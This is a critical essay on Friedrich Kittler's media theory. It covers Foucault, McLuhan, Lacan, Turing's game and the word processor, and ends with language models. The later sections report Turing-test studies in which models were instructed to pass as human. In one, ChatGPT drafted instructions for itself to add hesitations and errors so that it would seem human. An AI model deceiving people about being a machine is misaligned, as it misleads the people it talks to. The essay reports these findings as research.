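Kittler revises Foucault's date for the end of Man. Foucault had wagered that Man would vanish in the future, but Kittler replied in *Discourse Networks* that printed laments over the death of Man always come too late. In the book's foreword, Wellbery dates the break Foucault expected to the thirty or so years around 1900. Kittler also named a cause, which Foucault had deliberately avoided doing. As Sutherland and Patsoura point out, Foucault wrote in 1970 that explanations based on technological change, like those based on the spirit of the time, had struck him as "more magical than effective".

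Kittler exaggerates when he says that all of Foucault's analyses end before the new media arrive. The three counter-sciences at the end of *The Order of Things*, on which Kittler had built his 1980 introduction, belong to the age of the phonograph. Kittler also depends on libraries for his evidence, as Foucault did. In the preface to *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, he describes the book as a story made up of stories, most of them by writers who wrote down their astonishment at the new machines between 1880 and 1920. He reasonably argues that these writers registered the shock more acutely than people who have grown used to such devices, and admits that their stories cannot replace a history of technology.

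### McLuhan's extensions

The Canadian critic Marshall McLuhan, in *Understanding Media* (1964), described media as extensions of human beings, with the wheel extending the foot and electric media extending the nervous system. Kittler adopted McLuhan's ideas that the content of a medium is always another medium and that circuits matter more than messages. But he rejected the word "extension" because it presupposes that human beings are already complete before media extend them. Fliethmann sees this as the main difference between them. Kittler's preface begins "Media determine our situation". In it, he calls understanding media impossible, because the dominant technologies control what people understand, and dismisses "man as the creator of media" as a phantasm.

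Kittler and McLuhan are closer than this suggests. Sprenger notes that Kittler, in the preface he wrote for his examiners, called literature an "extension or replacement of the central nervous system". One of Kittler's examples from 1986 also supports McLuhan, because it shows that machines had to meet limits set by human bodies. Kittler says that engineers and salespeople compromise on how poor a television's sound may be, or how much a telephone may filter a beloved voice, and that our senses are the "dependent variable" of this compromise. But they can compromise only if they know what ears will tolerate. Film-makers likewise had to run their pictures fast enough for eyes to see movement.

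### Kant's circle again

Sutherland and Patsoura accuse Kittler of repeating the circular reasoning that Foucault found in the concept of Man, which treats findings from experience as conditions of all experience. Kittler says that media determine what anyone can experience, but he knows about phonographs as everyone does, from documents and the machines themselves. Foucault also warned that nobody can describe the archive they are speaking from, since its rules govern the description. Kittler partly agrees, writing in his preface that technologies that engulf writing make their own description impossible, but about a page later that the situation "becomes recognizable".

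Bernhard Siegert, a media theorist from Kittler's circle whom they quote, embraces the view they object to, that the conditions of experience are themselves things in the world. His position can be developed into a good reply to their objection. Anatomists discovered the lens of the eye by looking, even though the lens is a condition of seeing, and their work is not circular. The reasoning would be circular only if the condition were meant to justify knowledge, as Kant's conditions were, and not just to explain how people acquired it. A person can also describe one medium without standing outside all media. Kittler describes print by comparing it with the phonograph, and he mostly writes about media that were old by the 1980s.

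This reply weakens Kittler's claim, however, because it makes the technical a priori an ordinary cause. Such a cause needs evidence in each case, may have exceptions, and cannot determine in advance everything that people in a period are able to think. Kittler wanted to support his claim with historical evidence and still give it the scope of Kant's.

Sutherland and Patsoura add that Kittler remains centred on the human being, because he cares about media only as the source of the illusion of Man. This is less convincing, because someone can study a thing for its effects on people without believing that people cause it, as a geologist may do with earthquakes.

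### Bodies and perception

In *The Cultural Techniques of Time Axis Manipulation* (2006), the philosopher Sybille Krämer identifies what recording does to time as the core of Kittler's theory. Once a sound is on a cylinder, anyone can slow it down, repeat it or play it backwards, which is impossible with the event itself. She objects that Kittler leaves out the body and perception. Her objection has support in the 1986 book, where Kittler treats computer-generated sounds and images as surface effects for consumers and writes that what remains of people is what media can store and communicate.

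Wellbery, by contrast, had seen compassion for the suffering body as the ethical centre of *Discourse Networks*. Winthrop-Young, in *Krautrock, Heidegger, Bogeyman* (2011), admits that this sounds preposterous, given how often Kittler mocked other theorists' sentimentality about the body. He still thinks Wellbery was pointing to subtler parts of the book that German readers had overlooked.

Krämer and Wellbery can both be right. Kittler writes constantly about bodies being drilled, measured or recorded, and much less about people looking and listening. The listeners and viewers in the preface find happiness by hearing circuits in the synthesized sound of CDs or seeing them in disco lasers. This gap matters because his account of 1800 depends on perception. In that account, readers became souls through what they saw and heard inwardly. To show that this ended, Kittler would need evidence of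 what people experienced when they read novels after 1880. The existence of phonographs is not such evidence, and many people still hear a voice when they read.

### Do media determine our situation?

Critics most often call Kittler a technological determinist. Winthrop-Young thinks Kittler invited the charge, but also that no theorist except McLuhan has so often been wrongly reduced to it. The best defence is Kittler's own history, in which schools and states brought about one of his two great breaks, around 1800, through compulsory schooling and the teaching of reading. Nobody invented a new way of storing data then, and printing was already some 350 years old. He is therefore not a crude determinist, but this also means that changes in technology can explain only the other break.

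Kittler says that inventors needed the physiology of the senses before they could build a phonograph, so even around 1900 the machines did not simply come first. Scientists were already dividing the mind into separate functions by 1861, when the surgeon Paul Broca tied speech to a region of the brain, sixteen years before Edison's phonograph. Winthrop-Young has asked what causes media to change, if changes in media explain changes in knowledge.

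Kittler's usual answer is war, to which he attributes most technological inventions in his preface. The typewriter fits this explanation awkwardly. Remington, an arms manufacturer, took up Sholes's machine because the company's revenues had fallen after the American Civil War. Kittler could say that the war had built the factory, but the factory turned to typewriters because of the peace. Inventing a device also doesn't settle how people will use it. In 1878 Edison listed ten uses for the phonograph, among them recording the last words of the dying. John Durham Peters, whom Sutherland and Patsoura cite, complains that Kittler neglects the long, dull period of false starts and negotiations in which people work out what a new device is for.

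Kittler's argument holds up only as a claim about how media limit what people can do. Before the phonograph was invented in 1877, nobody could keep the voice of a dead parent, however much they wanted to. Literary historians had paid too little attention to facts of this kind.

Sprenger objects on different grounds, arguing that the computers Kittler describes are not connected and that he cannot do justice to networked media because he excludes the social. The point about computers is wrong for the 1986 book, which opens with a good forecast of optical fibre networks carrying films, music, phone calls and texts in one digital format. But the complaint about the social is fair. In Kittler's account, the Pentagon wants cables that will survive the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and everyone else gets entertainment as a by-product. He says little about what people might do to,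 or for, one another over the network.

Wellbery defends Kittler's omission of "society". He argues that the word had explained nothing in literary criticism and mainly signaled correct political sentiment, and that Kittler gained precision by studying particular systems. That is a good reason to drop the word, but a critic who drops it needs to give more detail about institutions. *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* gives less than *Discourse Networks* did, and it discusses laboratories and general staffs instead of schools and ministries. Kittler does better in the typewriter chapter, which describes how women took over office writing from male clerks.

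### Among the post-humanists

Post-humanists deny that human beings are the source or measure of culture and technology. Nicholas Gane used the phrase "radical post-humanism" in the title of a 2005 article on Kittler, while Sutherland and Patsoura prefer "anti-humanism". According to Winthrop-Young, Kittler differs from most English-speaking post-humanists. Many of them follow Derrida and question the boundary of the human without claiming that anyone has crossed it. They write about evolution and about animals, which hardly interest Kittler. They think humans and tools have shaped each other from the beginning, so there was never a purely human being for machines to replace, whereas Kittler prefers sharp breaks. In his later work he also followed Heidegger in asking how human beings relate to Being, a relation that Heidegger reserved for humans. Claudia Breger, whom Sutherland and Patsoura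 quote, sees a return of man in these last books and infers that man's demise was never complete.

The American critic N. Katherine Hayles is closer to Kittler and often cites him as a precedent. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) she argued that information always needs a material body, and Kittler would hardly have disagreed. But, as Sutherland and Patsoura explain, she rejects his one-way causation from media to people and looks for a more open relationship in which bodies and machines affect each other. Kittler, she writes, replaced foundations with "media horizons beyond which questions are forbidden to reach". Two such questions are why Remington wanted a typewriter and how much distortion telephone customers will accept, and the answers favour Hayles. Her version is harder to test, though, than Kittler's, which specifies a cause and a date that historians can check.

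## Human and machine thinking in Kittler's account

Kittler argues that the inner self was a by-product of reading. If so, people may have nothing that sets their thinking apart from a computer's. He draws this conclusion in the last few pages of the introduction to *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, relying on Lacan and on Alan Turing, the English mathematician who in 1936 described on paper a machine that could carry out any rule-governed computation.

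### From Lacan's coin tosses to Turing's game

Lacan called the symbolic, his order of signs, "the world of the machine". In a 1950s seminar on Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", he explained the idea with coin tosses. Suppose someone writes heads as + and tails as −, and gives a number to every three tosses in a row: 1 if all three are the same, 3 if they alternate, and 2 for anything else. Each group shares two tosses with the next, so the group after +++ must begin with ++, which makes it a 1 or a 2 but never a 3. If a string of 2s follows the 1, a 3 can come next only when the number of 2s is odd, and another 1 only when it is even. The numbers therefore follow a grammar, even though each toss is random.

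Kittler calls this a Markov chain, a random process in which the present state determines the probabilities of the next. He thinks signs govern people in the same way, whatever they mean to say. In his view, people are deluded in believing that consciousness makes them better than a calculating machine. He writes that people and computers are both subject to the signifier, Lacan's term for the sign as a bare mark, meaning that both "are run by programs".

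The coin tosses don't support Kittler's claim that people are programmed. Lacan's grammar rules out some sequences, and the coin toss determines which of the remaining ones occurs, whereas in an ordinary program the machine's state and input fix the next step. The rules of German or English are like Lacan's grammar in that they exclude most strings of words but still let a speaker say almost anything. Manfred Frank, one of the evaluators of Kittler's thesis, had argued that an individual must supply what the rules leave open. Kittler could reply that chance or the unconscious supplies it, but he would have to argue for that, and he only asserts that people are programmed.

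Kittler then takes up a question that Nietzsche asked in 1874, whether the people he saw were human or just "thinking, writing and speaking machines". In Kittler's view, Turing disposed of this question in 1950, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", by proposing a game. A computer and a person each exchange typed messages with a judge, who has to decide which is the person. Whenever the computer gives itself away, by making a mistake or, more likely, by not making any, it improves its program and the game continues. "In the Turing game, so-called Man coincides with his simulation", Kittler concludes. He adds that this is already the case because the judge sees only typescript, whereas handwriting would have shown the trace of a body. Turing, whose own handwriting had appalled his schoolteachers, left handwriting out of the test.

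### What the game can support

Kittler's sentence about Man and his simulation combines three claims: judges cannot tell a person's typed answers from a computer's, people and computers work in the same way, and people have no inner understanding that a computer lacks. He treats these claims as equivalent, but Turing's game can support only the first.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block showed why a machine's success in the game is little evidence of how it works. He imagined a machine with a stored reply for every sensible conversation that could fit into a fixed time. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many conversations to store, but it would succeed in the game by looking up each reply, which is not how people converse.

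The game adds nothing to Kittler's case about inner understanding, because it supports his opponents equally well. If nobody can tell the two players apart, one could infer that people lack consciousness, or just as well that the computer has it. Kittler chooses the first conclusion, which he had already reached with Lacan's help. Turing drew neither, and wrote in the same essay that there was a mystery about consciousness, but that he did not need to solve it to answer his own question.

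### Judges and machines since 2025

No computer could have passed the test in 1986, so even the claim about judges was a forecast at the time. It has since come true for typed conversation between strangers. In a 2025 study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had each judge chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, report that when the researchers had instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a character, judges chose it as the person in 73% of games, so they identified the real person less often than they would have by guessing at random.

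The results depended heavily on the instruction to play a character. Without it, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in only 36% of games and GPT-4o in 21%. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements into questions, in 23%. GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA, so these scores partly measure what judges expect a machine to sound like. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models".

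Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because developers have less Finnish text to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In May 2026 they had 36 people question ChatGPT 5.2 and another participant, with no time limit. Seventeen judges identified the person, sixteen chose the model and three were undecided. The researchers score this as (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03, on a scale where 1 means that every judge was right and 0 is chance performance. With so few judges, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for them. The model also had help because it was instructed to match the length of the human answer.

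In 23 rounds, the judges explicitly took colloquial language as a sign of a person. They were right in two, wrong in fifteen and undecided in six. One judge pointed to a missing comma and a slangy verb form. Kittler had expected a machine's lack of mistakes to give it away, but the instructions ChatGPT had drafted for itself for the experiment recommended incomplete sentences, small hesitations and some inconsistency. The judges inferred a living speaker from the unevenness of the writing, as Kittler says readers learned to do around 1800.

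Recent evidence supports Kittler's remark about typescript. *Human or Machine?*, a study of spoken dialogue published in February 2026, found that human judges could tell humans from machines about 73% of the time, while nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%. A voice carries the bodily noises that typescript leaves out. Speech systems may have improved since then, but the contrast suggests that machines are hard to identify in Turing's game partly because it is limited to typed text.

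Kittler also thought that programs could simulate the "so-called individuality" of a person's handwriting. Wellyanto and colleagues tried to simulate conversational style by giving a model ten years of one author's private messages. The author's friends and colleagues served as judges. They chose the author over the model in 13 of 20 rounds, and the model over friends imitating the author in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so it is still unclear whether a machine can pass for a particular person among friends.

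Segersven and Henttonen conclude that whether a machine passes Turing's game depends on what the judges know about AI as well as on the machine, so the result may change as people learn more. Kittler treats the game as if it had settled the matter permanently, even though he tied every other habit of reading to a particular period and might have been expected to do the same here.

### Under the word processor

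Kittler's view of what happens inside the machine is hard to reconcile with the idea that people and computers both run programs. His essay *There is No Software* (1995), first published in 1992, uses the word processor he wrote it on as an example. To start WordPerfect on an IBM computer of the time, a user typed "WP" and pressed Enter. The operating system, Microsoft DOS, read the keystrokes, found the file and worked out where in memory to put it before handing over control. DOS in turn depended on the BIOS, a set of elementary routines burned into a chip, which the computer needed in order to start. Below the BIOS are only transistors switching between voltages. Each layer hides the one below it, and Kittler concludes that "we simply do not know what our writing does."

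He blames commerce for much of this. Graphical interfaces let people use a computer without seeing how it works, and newer processors could keep "untrusted" programs and users away from the core of the operating system. Companies could then sell licences for what was physically a pattern of electrical charges. Kittler compares the layers to one-way functions in cryptography, which are easy to compute forwards but take impossibly long to reverse. Users likewise see the result but cannot work back to the steps that produced it.

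The complaint about ignorance was fair, but the title of the essay doesn't follow from it. WordPerfect ran on computers from many manufacturers and had the same faults on all of them. A programmer trying to find out why it printed a page wrongly would look in the code, because measuring voltages would not help. The title also conflicts with Kittler's own argument of 1986, which needs software to be real. Brains and silicon chips are very different hardware, so it makes little sense to say that people and computers are both run by programs if no program exists apart from a particular kind of machine.

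The essay is better on the limits of digital machines. Kittler argues that a programmable computer loses most of the interactions its parts could have, because engineers isolate its switches from one another. This isolation lets them combine standard switches to simulate almost anything, including a combination lock, which can itself only be a lock. Among *n* elements, possible interactions grow roughly as *n*², while Kittler cites a proof that the connections available to a programmable machine grow at most as √*n*. With four times as many elements, the number of possible interactions rises about sixteenfold, but the machine's upper limit only doubles.

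Kittler does not give the assumptions behind this limit, which makes it hard to assess. He argues more generally that waves, weather and living beings are not made of isolated switches, so a digital computer has to approximate them piece by piece and falls behind as the problem grows. This contrasts sharply with his 1986 introduction, where he wrote that "with numbers, everything goes".

Readers who knew only the earlier book could miss this change. The literary scholar Bruce Clarke (1999) objects to the book's "stark digital determinism" in *Friedrich Kittler's Technosublime*, his review of the English translation. Kittler had written that the predictable universe imagined by the mathematician Laplace gave way to the "factual predictability of finite-state machines". Clarke answers with chaos theory and with the computer pioneer John von Neumann's 1948 warning that machines with a finite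 number of digits cannot calculate with perfect precision.

Repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1, and dropping any whole part each time, shows what can go wrong. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left. Most numbers have endless digits, so the sequence never settles down. A computer that stores fifty digits runs out after fifty steps and gives 0 from then on.

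Clarke's objection therefore counts against the view that computers can predict nature indefinitely. It doesn't show that the computer is unpredictable, because the machine will arrive at the same wrong 0 every time. Kittler had already made much the same point in "There Is No Software", where he quotes Brosl Hasslacher of Los Alamos National Laboratory on the errors that arise when programmers break continuous processes into discrete steps.

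### Language models

David M. Berry, who writes on digital culture, has asked whether Kittler's descent from WordPerfect to voltages would work for a language model. Berry (2026), in *Vector Theory*, thinks it would not. A language model represents a word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that gives the word a position in a space. One common way to compare two words is by the angle between their vectors **a** and **b**:

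cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. In a famous example, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads to "queen". Berry argues that Kittler's method was to follow a signal through the hardware, but that in these models "there is no signal", only a field of relations among billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

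Engineers can still follow a prompt down through the software to multiplications on a chip, which works with zeros and ones. But they won't find a reason why the model produced one word rather than another. In WordPerfect they could have found one in the source code, because a programmer had written each step, whereas nobody wrote the model's weights. Berry has identified a real difference. Kittler's remark that we don't know what our writing does was about users, and it now also applies to the people who build the machines. But Berry goes too far in saying that there is "nothing to read" in the weights, since he also reports that researchers have traced some behaviours to particular circuits within models.

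Language models also count against Kittler's claim that there is no software. Developers can copy a model's weights onto chips from different manufacturers and get nearly the same answers. Kittler thought that densely connected systems would need new, non-programmable hardware, but in these models the connections are numbers in the memory of programmable chips. He could answer that programmability still has a drawback, which now appears in the electricity the chips consume.

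In her 2025 essay *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, Sybille Krämer considers whether people and machines work in the same way. She does not discuss Kittler, but her argument bears on his. She holds that people read written language for its meaning, while a model breaks it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how they are distributed. For example, the German word *Bank* means both a financial institution and a bench. A reader knows what each is for, while a model distinguishes them by the words that appear nearby, such as "credit" and "customer" for the institution and "pond" and "trees" for the bench.

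Krämer thinks that people sometimes work without using meaning. Someone doing long multiplication on paper follows rules for arranging signs and need not know why they give the right answer. For a while, that person does what a computer does. Kittler's claim is true of some human activities, and schools taught them long before there were computers. But Krämer objects to treating chatbots as proof of what human language has always been, because people also have bodies and live among things that are not text. Kittler's own use of Lacan supports her. He assigned the computer to the symbolic but never said that people live only in the symbolic. They also have the imaginary and the real, so "run by programs" could describe at most part of a person.

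Krämer's argument also has a weakness, because she describes people by what they understand but machines by what they calculate. Someone could describe a reader's brain as cells exchanging electrical pulses, and that description would leave out meaning too. Her distinction shows that a model need not process language as a reader does, but not that nothing in the model amounts to understanding. Turing's game likewise could not show that nothing in people amounts to understanding.

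Other scholars take up Kittler's few direct remarks on artificial intelligence. In the preface to *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, Kittler writes that data flows are vanishing into black boxes, which he calls artificial intelligences and pictures "bidding us farewell on their way to nameless high commands". *Franz Kafka's "Das Urteil" (1913) as Media History* (2025) uses this passage to interpret the end of Kafka's story "The Judgment". A son who writes letters quarrels with his father, who condemns him to drown. As the son drops from a bridge, an almost endless stream of traffic crosses it. The German word for traffic, *Verkehr*, can also mean communication. In this reading, the son stands for writing, the father for cinema and the traffic for AI, an entity that is indifferent to people and that they cannot understand.

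This is an ingenious reading, but it looks for a hidden meaning, which is what Kittler wanted critics to stop doing. The article also says that Turing proved humans and machines indistinguishable, when in 1950 he had only proposed a way to test whether they were. And it presents Kittler's machines as more independent than they are in the preface. The preface opens with the daily conferences of the German General Staff, and a high command is a military headquarters. Kittler feared that ordinary people and writers could no longer understand computers, and he suspected that armies controlled them.

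Kittler offers no proposals for keeping such machines safe or under control in the preface and introduction of 1986 or in "There Is No Software". The closest he comes to a remedy in his work is demanding that students of culture learn to program. His one suggestion about design, at the end of "There Is No Software", would make control harder. He imagines computers that exploit the electrical noise engineers try to suppress, with parts so densely connected that nobody could program them in the usual sense.
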